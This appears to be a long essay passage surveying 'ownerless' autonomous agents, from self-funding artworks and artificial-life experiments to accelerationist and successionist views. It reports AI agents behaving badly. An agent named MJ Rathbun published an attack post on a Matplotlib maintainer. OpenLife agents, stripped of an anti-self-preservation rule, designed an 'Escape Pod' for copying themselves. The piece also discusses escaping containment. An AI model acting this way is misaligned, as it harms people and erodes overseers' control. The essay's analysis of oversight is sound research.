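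This outcome would offer little reassurance to someone who released an ownerless agent. Hansjakob's reasons applied because people had kept control of the pills once they arrived. If an ownerless bot mailed drugs to strangers, nobody could say the drugs were safely behind glass. Vice pointed out that the case also didn't settle who is liable for a bot's crimes, because it never reached a court.

The artists could have closed the laptop at any time, and the money ran out after twelve weeks anyway. They gave up only the choice of what to buy, but the work depended on that. If they had approved each order, they would probably have refused the pills, and nobody would have had to decide who was responsible for them.

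The bot surprised people because it chose at random, not because it was intelligent. In the BBC's *My robot bought illegal drugs* (2015), Weisskopf said that visitors still wanted to turn this simple program into a living entity.

### Metal plants and a forest

Primavera De Filippi, an artist and legal scholar, started making Plantoids in 2014. A Plantoid is a welded metal sculpture of a plant, linked to a smart contract that collects cryptocurrency. In 2026 she explained to Meier, in *When the Artwork Hires the Artist*, how Plantoids reproduce:

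1. Someone sends cryptocurrency to the Plantoid and receives a digital "seed", a unique token that they can keep or sell.
2. Each time a seed changes hands, a royalty goes back to the Plantoid.
3. When the contract has collected enough money, it invites proposals for a new Plantoid.
4. The seed holders vote, and the contract pays the winner to build it.

De Filippi was studying the law of blockchains and wanted people to see the legal problems for themselves. It is unclear who counts as the author of a seed, since the law doesn't recognise a machine as an author and neither she nor the donor designed it. It is also unclear who could sue an artist who took the commission and built nothing.

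"You can't buy a Plantoid because it owns itself," according to Bitcoin Magazine's *Plantoids*. However, Gazelli Art House, a commercial gallery, lists one in its online shop, on a page titled *Plantoid14*, as a sculpture of scrap metal and electronics. Both descriptions can be true if a collector can own the physical sculpture while the money stays in the contract.

De Filippi designed Plantoids so that they can't die. If no one donates, the contract stays inactive until someone does. But the services that connect the sculpture to the blockchain keep becoming obsolete, and she has to repair them. "Autonomy is an aspiration," she told Meier. If she stopped, the contract might hold its money forever while the sculpture did nothing.

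*terra0* (Seidler, Kolling and Hampshire, 2016), which started as a student project at the University of the Arts in Berlin, cites Larsen's cube as a predecessor and proposes a forest that buys itself. The founders buy land and sign it over to a smart contract, which gives them tokens that record what it owes them. Every six months, a program counts the trees in satellite images and works out how many could be cut without shrinking the forest. The contract sells licences to log those trees and uses the income to buy back the tokens. If the land cost €50,000 and the forest made €5,000 a year, it would pay off its founders in ten years, ignoring interest. It could then save up for more land.

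Hampshire told the Institute of Network Cultures in *Terra0* (2016) that the group wanted to see what would happen with a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), not to preserve nature. A DAO's rules and money are held in smart contracts, and the group chose a forest because it was a simple way for such a contract to support itself. The founders would still have had to adjust the simplest version of the program by hand. By the paper's own count, that version met only three of seven criteria for an autonomous agent.

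*The New Autonomous Forest Experiment on Ethereum* (Peaster, 2025) describes the forest that terra0 eventually created, Autonomous Forest, whose land near Beelitz in Brandenburg belongs to a German non-profit association. People who buy tokens and lock them up can vote on how to run the forest, and the association must carry out their decisions if they are lawful and fit its mission. The forest no longer sells logging licences to buy itself, because the project now aims to take the land out of the market. Its motto is "for all, owned by none", but the association is its legal owner. The association's ordinary members pay €50 a year and are expected to take an active part in meetings, according to the LAS Art Foundation. By July 2026, the project's organisers were presenting this structure to other groups as a possible model, in a DWeb Camp talk listed as *Building a DAO Within German Law*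 (2026).

### An AI artist with a treasury

Botto, which the German artist Mario Klingemann started in 2021, makes pictures and sells them. Simon Hudson, who co-leads the project, describes the weekly routine to Meier in *Inside the BottoDAO*. Botto generates about 70,000 images, and a "taste model" trained on earlier votes picks out a much smaller set. People who hold Botto's token vote on these, and the winner goes to auction. The voters share the proceeds with a treasury that pays for servers and development. Klingemann told Fortune (2025) that Botto sells images to make the money "that keeps it alive". The votes also gradually train the system on what voters like.

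Botto's review of 2025 reports sales of about $1.84 million before marketplace fees, an average of roughly $35,000 a week. That average is inflated by the sale of a single early work, which brought in 100 of the year's 645 ether (the currency of Ethereum). But the model in Qu and colleagues' example costs $168 a week to run, so Botto's sales could plainly pay for its computing many times over.

Those sales would probably stop without people. Members organise exhibitions, publish books and negotiate with galleries. For example, in a proposal for a June 2026 release, BottoDAO set out which picture to send to a group show and offered its partners half the proceeds. Hudson also admits that buyers give Botto the benefit of the doubt because they trust Klingemann.

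Botto's members can decide what happens to it, so it isn't ownerless. Only 100 to 200 people vote in a typical week, and those with more tokens have more votes, which is why Hudson calls the structure plutocratic. Botto's artistic independence also depends on a person, Klingemann, who acts as a guardian and makes sure that nobody turns it into a tool by telling it what to draw.

The team wants Botto to depend less on people. Its plans for 2026 included automating more of the sales process, running Botto in several places at once and setting aside enough money to cover its minimum running costs. Hudson said the goal was for the core process to last "long beyond us". No one had proposed removing the members' power to change or stop Botto, but a self-funding artist that ran in several places would be much easier to turn into an ownerless agent than Larsen's cube would be.

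### Truth Terminal

Truth Terminal, a chatbot with an account on X, is the best known of these works and the one people most often describe as independent. Andy Ayrey, a performance artist and web designer in New Zealand, launched it in June 2024. According to dev.ua, he further trained Meta's open-weight model Llama on his conversations with Anthropic's Claude Opus. In those conversations, he discussed memes, his private life and psychedelics while trying to get Claude past its restrictions. The bot posted crude jokes and manifestos, asked for LSD and attracted a partly religious following. "Truth Terminal claims to be sentient, but it claims a lot of things," Ayrey says in the BBC's *An AI became a crypto millionaire* (2025). It has also claimed to be a forest, a god and Ayrey himself.

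Ayrey helped shape Truth Terminal's output. A language model can continue any text in many ways, and he described in the Collective Intelligence Project's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons* how he would "select branches", find the interesting parts and go on from there. The person choosing has a great deal of influence even if they never write a word. If a model offers ten continuations at each of six steps, they choose one path out of a million. It is unclear how many of the posts came about this way.

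IQ.wiki reports that in October 2024 Ayrey stressed that the bot wrote its tweets autonomously. The bot could have written the tweets itself even if he selected them. He doesn't seem to have been hiding his role, and he was openly puzzled about whether the "agent" was the model, the bot or the ideas that spread from it. He also said that the model's humour had persuaded him to act on its behalf.

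The money came from people who found the bot entertaining or hoped to profit from it:

- In July 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, after checking that the bot was genuine, gave it $50,000 in bitcoin with no conditions, according to All Global News' *Truth Terminal*.
- Fans later created a cryptocurrency token called GOAT based on its posts. The price shot up when Truth Terminal endorsed it. Andreessen said he had nothing to do with the token.
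- Promoters of similar tokens sent some to the bot's wallet in the hope that it would mention them, as index.vn reports.

All Global News puts the wallet's value at about $37.5 million. *AI bot becomes crypto millionaire and demands to be recognized as human* gives a peak of $66 million, but that figure includes Ayrey's own wallets. Both figures depend on token prices that would have fallen if anyone had tried to sell all the tokens at once. At those prices, $37.5 million would run the model in Qu and colleagues' example for more than 4,000 years. Truth Terminal could therefore pay for itself, but its money came from a craze that another agent could not count on repeating.

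The bot could not spend this money by itself. According to All Global News, any withdrawal needed approval from both Ayrey and a group called the Truth Terminal council. Ayrey compared the arrangement to the "trust fund of a child star". He discussed spending with the bot and said he would consider requests within reason. It asked for $1 million to make a film and for money to "buy" Andreessen. In October 2024, Ayrey disclosed that he had also received 1.25 million GOAT as gifts. He said trading on his inside knowledge would be wrong and promised to leave his holdings alone until he set up a transparent way of governing them.

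In early 2025 Ayrey set up a non-profit foundation, the Truth Collective, to hold Truth Terminal's cryptocurrency and intellectual property until AIs can legally own property and pay taxes. He was still building the foundation that October, when the BBC described him asking the bot what it wanted and then trying to carry out its wishes. He has also sold the bot's holdings of a token called Fartcoin. Jakobson reports in *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI's Future* that this was a private sale on condition that the tokens be "held responsibly". Ayrey acted like a trustee in choosing a buyer and setting terms. Truth Terminal still had human keepers at the start of 2026, who were meant to stay until governments changed the law.

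Many accounts don't mention the keepers. Hu and colleagues write that Truth Terminal "independently manages" its account and its wallet, and that supporters trust such agents because no human operator can manipulate them. The withdrawal rules contradict the claim about the wallet, and Ayrey's description of selecting branches casts doubt on the claim about the account. If supporters did trust the bot because they thought no one could manipulate it, they were mistaken.

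### Whether the art needs real autonomy

People looked after every one of these works. They mostly said so openly, while journalists, researchers and fans exaggerated the works' autonomy. A headline about an artwork that owns itself is therefore very weak evidence that nobody can stop it, or that anyone has come close to releasing an ownerless agent.

It also suggests that most artists can do without real autonomy. Larsen's buyers feel insecure about their property even though they could unplug it. De Filippi's questions about authorship arise as soon as a contract pays an artist, whether or not the artist can repair the sculpture. Truth Terminal's audience enjoyed the bot and made it rich while Ayrey was selecting branches. Staged autonomy is a better choice for an artist who mainly wants attention, because the artist keeps control and can repair the work, exhibit it again and withdraw it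 if it hurts somebody.

However, two of the motives give artists a reason to go beyond staging autonomy and actually give up control. The first is curiosity about what a system would do with nobody in charge, which terra0 originally wanted to find out. Staging can't answer that question, because the artists could always rescue the forest from a bad decision. terra0 hasn't answered it either, because it gave its forest an association and a council.

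The second motive is to make losing control the subject of the work. An artist who says that no one can stop a piece, but secretly keeps a password, can be accused of faking it. !Mediengruppe Bitnik came close to giving up control in 2007 with *Opera Calling*. They hid mobile phones in the Zurich opera house, which relayed performances to people whom a machine called at random, and told the management that they would not stop until it had found every phone. Nobody else knew how many there were. The management threatened to have the army search the building and eventually found some old Nokias. The artists could still have ended the piece themselves, but they deliberately left other people to hunt for its parts, as people would have to do with an agent that ran in many places.

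Few of these artists needed much money or skill. Larsen and the founders of terra0 were students, and the darknet bot cost $1,200. An artist today could download an open-weight model far more capable than the one behind Truth Terminal. It is therefore plausible that some people are planning releases as performance art, as the policy writer Dean Ball has reported. But so far, the artists with the most money or land at stake have added human oversight through trustees, councils and voters.

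## Artificial-life researchers and curious experimenters

Artificial-life researchers try to produce lifelike processes, such as reproduction and evolution, in computers and other artificial media. Many share terra0's curiosity about what a system would do with nobody in charge, and they also have a scientific reason not to intervene. They hope to achieve open-ended evolution, which keeps producing new forms indefinitely, as life on Earth seems to do, but a researcher who decides which programs survive will tend to get things they could already imagine.

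### Tierra

The biologist Tom Ray first ran an experiment called Tierra in January 1990, which Levy (1992) describes in *Artificial life*. Ray put an 80-instruction program, the "ancestor", into a block of computer memory, where it did nothing except copy itself. The copies took turns using the processor. Once the memory was 80% full, a routine called the reaper began deleting programs, mostly the oldest and those that made errors. The system also flipped bits at random and introduced copying mistakes, so some offspring differed from their parents.

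Ray wrote only the ancestor, and the other programs evolved from it. Shorter programs took less time to copy, and a 79-instruction mutant soon overtook the ancestor. Then a 45-instruction parasite spread. It was too short to copy itself, so it used the copying code of its longer neighbours. Some hosts became immune because they stopped posting their location in memory, but new parasites evolved that could get round this. Later, "hyper-parasites" diverted processor time from the parasites and drove them extinct. The hyper-parasites came to rely on each other's code to reproduce, which let a 27-instruction cheat intercept the code on its way between them.

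Ray writes in *Evolution of Complexity* that Tierra inevitably stops producing anything new and enters permanent stasis, and that the individual programs generally did not become more complex. *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* reports measurements from a run that gave small programs no advantage, in which the programs grew longer but no more complex.

Ray originally planned to let his programs evolve in the memory of a real computer, with metal bars over its disk drive and serial port. About a year earlier, a Cornell student's "Internet Worm" had spread across the network. Levy points out that natural selection would have favoured the programs that were hardest to eradicate, so over generations they could have become better at copying themselves faster than they were removed. Two artificial-life researchers, Chris Langton and Doyne Farmer, persuaded Ray to simulate an imaginary computer inside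 the real one. Programs written in the imaginary computer's language would not work anywhere else. The simulation also let Ray repeat a run exactly and recover anything he had missed, according to the University of Delaware Messenger.

### A nature reserve on the internet

Ray thought evolution had stalled because Tierra's world was too small and simple. In *A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms* (1995), he asked people to donate spare processor time on thousands of connected computers. The programs would evolve freely across all of them, and he hoped for a digital version of the Cambrian explosion, the burst of evolution that produced most of the complexity of life on Earth. He called the project a reserve because he was also trying to save real rain forest, and he presented both plans in *A Proposal to Create Two Biodiversity Reserves*.

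On a single machine, a program of 20 to 60 bytes that copies itself quickly will beat a more complex one that takes longer to copy. On a network, the extra complexity might be worth the longer copying time. Computers have more processing time to spare when their users are asleep, so programs might migrate around the planet to stay on the night side, and a program that could detect idle machines would have an advantage. The programs could not all fit on the best machine, so they would also have to respond to each other. Ray expected these interactions to matter most in the end. He had seen rain forests growing on plain white sand, where hundreds of thousands of species had adapted mainly to each other rather than to the sand. The California Academy of Sciences reports Ray's estimate that getting enough complexity into one machine would have taken a $300 million computer.

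Ray also explained why nobody should steer the process. Farmers can breed poor wild corn into high-yield corn, but they could not breed algae into corn. Someone who had seen only algae would not think of corn, and even an expert on corn would not know which steps led there. Intervening would probably just reduce diversity. Ray therefore wanted "digital naturalists" to watch the wild programs and pick out any that looked useful. Companies could then breed these in captivity and neuter them before sale so they would not multiply on customers' computers.

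Ray answered fears that the organisms would escape by saying they ran only on an imaginary computer. To a real machine, a Tierran organism was only data, and all messages between machines went through software that did not evolve. He compared this to email, saying that people are beyond control and sometimes malicious, but their messages cross the network harmlessly because they are just data. He promised hard limits on how much each organism could send, and Sun Microsystems hired a security expert, Tsutomu Shimomura, to review the project.

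The email comparison became less convincing because criminals soon learned to spread malicious programs through attachments. Ray's main argument was still sound, because an escaped organism could not have run outside Tierra. Agents built on language models have no such barrier, and they use the same websites and kinds of accounts as everyone else.

Volunteers could also take their machines out of the reserve at any time, though Ray asked them for a long-term commitment. He wanted the reserve to become a permanent part of the internet if complex software started to evolve.

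The tests were much smaller than the proposal. *Network Tierra* (Ray, 1998) lists about 150 machines at universities and institutes in Japan, the United States and Europe. Ray seeded them with an organism made of ten "cells", or parts of the program that ran at the same time. Two cells copied the code, while the other eight gathered data about other machines to decide where to send the offspring. To stop simple programs that only copied themselves on the same machine from taking over, Ray added an "apocalypse" that killed everything on a machine at random intervals.

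Ray (1998) found bugs that had kept the organisms from sensing about 90% of the network, and he fixed them at the end of October 1997. *Functional Sensory System*, which covers the later runs, reports that the results were then completely different and that the sensing cells survived indefinitely. In some organisms, these cells split into two groups with different tasks, raising the number of cell types from two to three. Ray took this as a first sign of the kind of change he was looking for, but he also admitted that digital evolution had "a very limited record of accomplishments" and that nobody knew its potential.

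### A contract that lives for itself

Ray's organisms ran on donated computing, but later researchers designed some that would have to pay for their own. In *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain*, Masumori, Maruyama and Ikegami (2024) set out to make an agent that "lives for itself, not as a tool for humans". Each agent is a smart contract with a short genome, which it uses to generate a picture of a coloured, branching figure. It sells tokens linked to the picture, and when it has saved enough ether, it can copy itself with a mutated genome. The offspring look and behave differently from their parent, and those whose pictures sell well can produce more offspring.

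A smart contract cannot start running by itself, so someone outside has to call it. The designers therefore had the contract pay callers slightly more than the call costs them. The caller only triggers the action, which the contract's code determines. Masumori and colleagues wrote that after deployment they would no longer control the agents and would be "on equal footing with them", selling them services as anyone else could.

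They ran the system in 2022 on Rinkeby, a test network for Ethereum programs, where it grew to 225 agents. They planned to deploy a final version on the main network in time for that year's artificial-life conference. The test showed that the copying worked, but because ether on a test network has no monetary value, it didn't show that the agents could earn enough to sustain themselves. A contract like this could be ownerless on the main network with little danger, because it can do little except sell pictures and copy itself.

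### Spore.fun

Spore.fun, the experiment in which agents breed new agents, put language models into a similar scheme and exposed them to real markets. Marvin Tong and the Phala Network team launched it on 25 December 2024. Hu and Rong (2025), in *Spore in the Wild*, describe an agent's life:

1. The agent issues its own cryptocurrency token and promotes it on X.
2. It uses money from the token to rent the sealed hardware it runs on.
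3. If the token's fully diluted valuation (its price multiplied by the total number of tokens) reaches $500,000, the agent can reproduce. Its offspring inherit a file of settings with random changes, for instance to how often they post.
4. If the agent misses that target within a set period, such as 14 days, it shuts itself down.

The project's credo was that "AI must be created only by AI". Humans were meant to watch, trade tokens and talk to the agents, but not interfere with how they ran.

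Hu and Rong studied 17,214 posts the first agent made between January and April 2025. They also traced the agents' transactions and interviewed two of the developers. The first agent had two children, Adam and Eve. Six agents followed in the third generation, four in the fourth and one in the fifth. By 18 May 2025, only the original was still running. Its token was valued at $1.1 million, and its wallet held about $114,000.

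Traders known as snipers did much of the damage by watching the public wallets that paid for new launches and immediately buying up a new agent's tokens, which left little for ordinary buyers. The developers first released a patch that spread the money over seven possible launches, but this annoyed legitimate users. They then wrote a version that tested several launches, abandoned any with suspicious buying and announced the address only when the buying looked natural. Meanwhile, trolls discovered that if they repeated an insult often enough, it would enter an agent's memory and the agent would start repeating it.

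Adam and Eve had identical code and had been running separately for about two weeks when a developer suggested letting the community contribute to their children's "DNA". Adam posted that it wanted no human-interaction features in its bloodline, while Eve welcomed the idea. Hu and Rong attribute the difference to the agents' memories, which shaped what the same language model produced, rather than to any intention.

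The agents were less independent than the credo implied. The developers could shut down any agent with a kill switch, and X could suspend accounts or demand a verified phone number.

### Whether the agents evolved or buyers chose them

Evolution by natural selection requires offspring to inherit differences that affect their survival. Spore.fun had inheritance and mutation, and many of its agents died, but it is much less clear that the inherited differences affected which ones died.

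Breeders predict the effect of selection with the equation R = h²S. S is how far the chosen parents exceed the average in some trait, h² is the share of the variation in that trait that offspring can inherit, and R is how much the next generation improves. Suppose the agents that reproduced had tokens worth $400,000 more than average. If a tenth of the variation in token value came from the agents' settings files, their offspring's tokens would be worth $40,000 more than average. If all of it came from luck and fashion, the offspring would gain nothing, no matter how many agents the market eliminated.

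Fourteen agents are far too few to estimate h², but what Hu and Rong saw suggests that it was low. Buyers put a lot of money into Adam's and Eve's tokens almost as soon as they existed, before either agent had done much to earn it. Hu and Rong conclude that hype mattered more than any trait in the agents' design. The most useful adaptation, the defence against snipers, came from programmers. Buyers may have influenced the variation too, since *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (Chaffer, Cotlage and Goldston, 2025) describes a rule that let an agent's token holders vote on the characteristics of its children.

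Human buyers therefore did most of the selecting. That does not by itself rule out evolution, since bees select flowers and most of Ray's rain-forest species adapted to other species. Suzuki (2026), in *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, treats human purchases as the fitness signal in Masumori, Maruyama and Ikegami's contract, where buyers at least chose between pictures that depended on the genome. Human choice can also produce novelty. On Picbreeder, a website described in Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026), people with no set goal picked images they found interesting, and over many generations these developed into faces, animals and skulls. But someone who buys a token because they expect its price to rise may not care what the agent behind it is like. Hu and Rong themselves say the five generations did not demonstrate open-ended evolution.

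### Agents on an allowance

The contract's three designers and two colleagues have since tried again with language models. In *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026), they gave six agents persistent memories, online accounts and budgets, and let them run. An agent that spent its whole budget would count as dead. The paper covers roughly the first twelve weeks, up to mid-June 2026, and the agents were still running when it was written. The agents did not reproduce, so the project tested whether they could maintain themselves, not whether they could evolve.

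The agents ran on OpenClaw, whose standard instructions included "do not pursue self-preservation, replication, resource acquisition, or power-seeking". Masumori and colleagues deleted this line and told the agents that they were artificial life. The agents then started doing far more unprompted, though the researchers acknowledge that the new wording may explain much of the change. The agents designed an "Escape Pod" procedure that would let an encrypted copy of an agent move elsewhere once the group agreed that the agent's host had died.

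The agents started with a fixed balance of $600, and none earned enough to support itself before the money ran out. In May, the researchers began paying a basic income of $15 a day. The first money any agent earned on its own was $5, when a stranger bought a book of essays that an agent called sami had compiled.

Masumori and colleagues partly blame an internet built for humans, with phone verification and tests that exclude machines. They also found that models that competently solve an assigned problem are much worse at finding the problems they need to solve to survive. Stronger agents than those in the study were available by the end of 2026 and might well do better.

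The researchers controlled the budgets, monitored the agents and could halt any of them. Five of the six agents depended on closed models that Anthropic, Google or OpenAI could cut off, while the sixth used a local copy of Google's open-weight model Gemma. Masumori and colleagues saw no attempts to get round containment, but they say a contained deployment like this cannot guarantee safety.

### A "social experiment" on GitHub

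Some people just want to see what an agent will do, with no theory of evolution to test. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun offered a small performance improvement to Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. It was responding to a task labelled "Good first issue", according to Willison (2026). Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, closed the pull request. The agent then wrote a blog post accusing him of prejudice and gatekeeping, and posted a link to it in the discussion.

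The agent's operator came forward anonymously several days later, and Shambaugh published their explanation in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator had wanted to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source scientific software by finding bugs, fixing them and submitting the fixes. They thought of this as "a kind of social experiment".

They supervised the agent very little. They had it schedule its own checks of GitHub, the site where developers share code, and write a blog so that they could read about its work instead of getting messages. Their messages to the agent were usually five to ten words long. When it told them about a comment, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They said that they neither ordered the attack nor read it before it appeared. After the agent reported complaints, they told it, "you should act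 more professional".

A plain-English personality file probably contributed to the attack. It called the agent a "scientific programming God" and told it not to stand down if it was right. It also invited the agent to edit the file, and the operator did not know when the line about standing down had appeared.

An anonymous operator has good reason to play down their role. Shambaugh put the chance that the agent acted without direction at 75%, that the operator ordered or approved the attack at 20%, and that a human was pretending to be an agent at 5%. His evidence for autonomy is a continuous 59-hour stretch of activity and long posts that appeared too fast for a person to have researched and written them. But he had no logs of what the operator told the agent, so these figures are informed guesses.

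The maintainers had not agreed to take part in an experiment, and the operator never explained why the agent kept running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh suspects the operator was too curious about what would happen next to stop it. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's conditional apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize."

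The operator's precautions were for their own benefit. They ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine to keep their personal data from leaking, whereas Ray's virtual computer protected everyone else. They also switched between models from several companies so that no single company would see everything the agent was doing. But MJ Rathbun still had an owner. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down, and its GitHub account became inactive.

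### Whether curiosity requires giving up control

Experimenters seem able to study open-ended evolution without giving up the ability to intervene, as long as they don't use it. Ray's argument about algae and corn is a reason to leave the programs alone, but programs left alone will evolve the same way whether or not he has an off switch. Keeping control also lets him fix mistakes. If he couldn't have changed network Tierra's code in 1997, his organisms would have remained unable to sense most of the network, and he might have mistaken a programming error for a fact about evolution.

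Experimenters who can intervene tend to do so. Spore.fun's developers wrote patches to save the next generation, and the OpenLife researchers introduced an allowance when their agents ran out of money. Both decisions were reasonable, but they made it harder to tell how the agents would have fared alone. Hu and Rong ask whether agents that need constant help are really evolving in the wild or in "a heavily curated, albeit dangerous, digital terrarium". A purist might conclude that an experiment is convincing only if nobody can rescue the agents.

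Readers of an experiment mainly need to know what the researchers did, so researchers can make a hands-off experiment convincing without releasing an agent that no one controls. They could announce in advance when they will step in, publish a log of every intervention, or give the off switch to an outsider who may use it only to prevent harm. The blockchain builders who gave interviews had a better reason to give up control, because their customers feared theft.

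An agent might also behave differently if it has information about an off switch. OpenLife's agents could find out about the study they were in, and sometimes discussed it. But this problem comes from the information agents can get about the switch, so researchers could study it by varying that information while keeping the switch.

Simulations can meet some of the field's needs without any release. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) studies simulated agents that have no explicit rewards and evolve through reproduction. Large, stable environments helped them evolve behaviours such as gathering resources over long distances, according to the Kempner Institute's *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?*. Ray turned to the internet partly because he could not run a big enough world on one machine, which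 is less of an obstacle now. Simulated worlds still lack real customers, scammers and trolls, but OpenLife shows that agents can encounter all of these while their makers keep an off switch.

Giving up control makes more sense for someone who wants to create life than for someone who wants to study it. If living "for itself" means that no human can end the agent's life at will, an off switch defeats the purpose. That definition is demanding, since a cow is alive even though a farmer can have it slaughtered. Masumori, Maruyama and Ikegami, who came closest to this position with their contract in 2022, have become more careful as their agents have become more capable. They and their OpenLife colleagues can halt every agent, and worries about security and misuse make them cautious about releasing the full code.

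Researchers like these have the skill to launch an agent that nobody controls, and the cost need not stop them, since an allowance of $15 a day comes to about $5,500 a year. Amateurs can start with free software such as OpenClaw and a personality file in plain English. Amateurs are more worrying, because a university or company can ask its researchers how they will stop an agent, while nobody has to approve a hobbyist's experiment. However, a hobbyist who wants to watch an agent gains nothing by giving up the means to stop it, so they are more likely to end up with an ownerless agent by giving it its own money and then losing interest.

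## Accelerationists, successionists and worshippers of AI

Someone with strong beliefs about AI's place in the world might have a reason to destroy an agent's off switch, which a curious hobbyist lacks. People often lump three such beliefs together. Accelerationists want to speed up technological progress, in this case in AI. Successionists think it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to replace humanity. Devotional groups treat AI as sacred. Someone can hold one of these beliefs and reject the others. An accelerationist may only want faster growth and better medicine, and a successionist may want AI development to go slowly so that the successor turns out well.

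### Progress without restraint

The British philosopher Nick Land developed the best-known early version of accelerationism in the 1990s. He treated capitalism as an intelligence that builds itself through technology and will keep doing so regardless of what happens to people. In *Meltdown* (1994), he wrote, "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future."

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is more cheerful. The physicist Guillaume Verdon, using the name Beff Jezos, announced it on Twitter in May 2022, as The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* recounts. In a conversation transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), he recalled that the founders met in online audio chats about the meaning of life and bonded over a shared dislike: "We started ripping on EAs and AI safety". (EAs are effective altruists, many of whom worry about AI.)

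Verdon's founding text, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, argues from physics to politics:

1. Matter tends to arrange itself in ways that capture energy and use it up. Life copies itself because more copies use up more energy.
2. Intelligence helps living things find energy. Companies, states and markets are larger organisms that do the same.
3. Competition between many different approaches finds useful things better than central control does, because nobody can model a chaotic society well enough to steer it.
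4. People should therefore let the whole system adapt by itself and help it go faster.

Verdon relies on a theorem that compares how likely a small system is to follow a path with how likely it is to follow the same path in reverse. The more heat the path releases, the less likely the reverse is. That explains why some processes rarely undo themselves, but it doesn't show that the universe favours civilisations that burn more energy, let alone that anyone ought to help. A contributor to the forum thread *What are some good critiques of e/acc* complains that when critics object that the physics creates no duty to help, e/acc supporters reply that it is pointless to fight the universe because you will lose, but an outcome that is certain doesn't need anyone's help either.

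To argue for competition, Verdon cites the statistician Ronald Fisher's theorem that average fitness rises faster when fitness varies more. Suppose half of a population of agents grows by 10% a month and the other half by 30%, for an average of 20%. After a month, the faster kind makes up 54% of the population, and average growth has risen to about 20.8%. If every agent had grown by 20%, the average would have stayed the same. However, fitness here only means how fast something multiplies. If the faster agents grow by stealing computing power, the theorem implies that agents that steal will become more common.

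Supporters of e/acc trust markets to keep AI from killing everyone. In the discussion of *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, one supporter rejects the charge that e/acc accepts that outcome. He says Verdon doesn't expect it to happen, because a world with less consciousness would have less value, and that the real disagreement is about whether markets naturally align AI with people. Markets put some pressure on an agent that needs paying customers, but none on an agent that can steal what it needs.

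Accelerationists mostly object to regulators, not owners. A thousand companies that each control their own agents would provide all the variety Fisher's theorem requires. Verdon himself founded a company that aims to build the world's most efficient computers, according to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Accelerationists have a reason to prefer ownerless agents only if governments start ordering owners to halt their agents, because regulators would then have no one to give that order to.

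The *Notes* also include successionist views. Verdon writes that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" and that intelligence will have to move into non-biological forms to reach the stars. He attributes the stronger version of this view, which he calls post-humanism, only to "parts of e/acc", himself included.

### AI in humanity's place

The roboticist Hans Moravec called future machines "mind children" and said he was less alarmed than many people because he saw them as humanity's offspring. In *The Artilect War* (2005), the AI researcher Hugo de Garis predicted that "Cosmists", who want to build godlike machines, would fight a catastrophic war with "Terrans", who want to stop them.

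Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on how machines learn from trial and error, gives a more careful argument. He told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that succession to AI, or to humans augmented by AI, is inevitable. He argued that no government or consensus directs all of humanity, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time.

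The last of these premises is the weakest, since the cleverest people don't usually run countries, although a much wider gap in intelligence might matter more. Even if all four are true, succession wouldn't necessarily be good, and Sutton acknowledges that some outcomes would be bad. He has a separate argument for welcoming it. He sees designed minds as the fourth great stage of the universe, after dust, stars and life, and thinks people can choose whether to regard AIs as offspring to be proud of or strangers to fear.

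Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, wants humanity to work towards a "worthy successor", an AI so far beyond humans that people would want it to replace them. In September 2025 he held an invitation-only symposium on the idea at the New York Academy of Sciences, which Vox attended. He compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. If AI could carry the flame much further and have experiences more valuable than any human's, he asked, shouldn't people let it? The astronomer Martin Rees attaches a similar condition in the title of his interview for Faggella's series The Trajectory, *If they're conscious, we should step aside*.

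Ginevra Lily Davis goes further in *The Silicon Man*, an essay in Arena, and proposes that building superintelligence could be the meaning of human life. She takes a test from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined people discovering that aliens had bred them for food. They would know their purpose but would not accept it as the meaning of their lives, because it is neither noble nor comforting. Davis thinks creating greater minds passes this test because it matters on a cosmic scale and because ordinary people have contributed to it through the writing that companies use to train AI. She also says that a superintelligence might destroy humanity out of indifference.

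### What people wrote and what others say they believe

Elon Musk's views show how hard it can be to tell whether someone is a successionist. Davis quotes Musk's 2014 hope that humans are "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". A boot loader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Davis also quotes Musk's 2025 remark that humans increasingly appear to be one. In October 2026 Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

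*Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that many readers of Musk's post concluded he now wants AI to replace humanity, and quotes the AI critic Gary Marcus calling the post terrifying. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) says more cautiously that Musk "seems to now have made peace with this possibility". The post calls the spread of superintelligence a success, but it doesn't say what should happen to humans afterwards. The Google co-founder Larry Page is a weaker example. His reputation as a successionist rests largely on a 2015 argument in which he accused Musk of "speciesism", and the story comes from people other than Page.

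Critics also disagree about who counts as a successionist. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, reserves the term for people who want separately created AIs to displace humans. Many more people in Silicon Valley, Torres says, want to become posthuman themselves by enhancing their bodies or uploading their minds. Torres thinks ordinary humans would die out either way, because posthumans would have no use for them, but someone can want to become posthuman and reject that prediction. Torres concedes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and one of the examples, would probably never say publicly that humans should die out.

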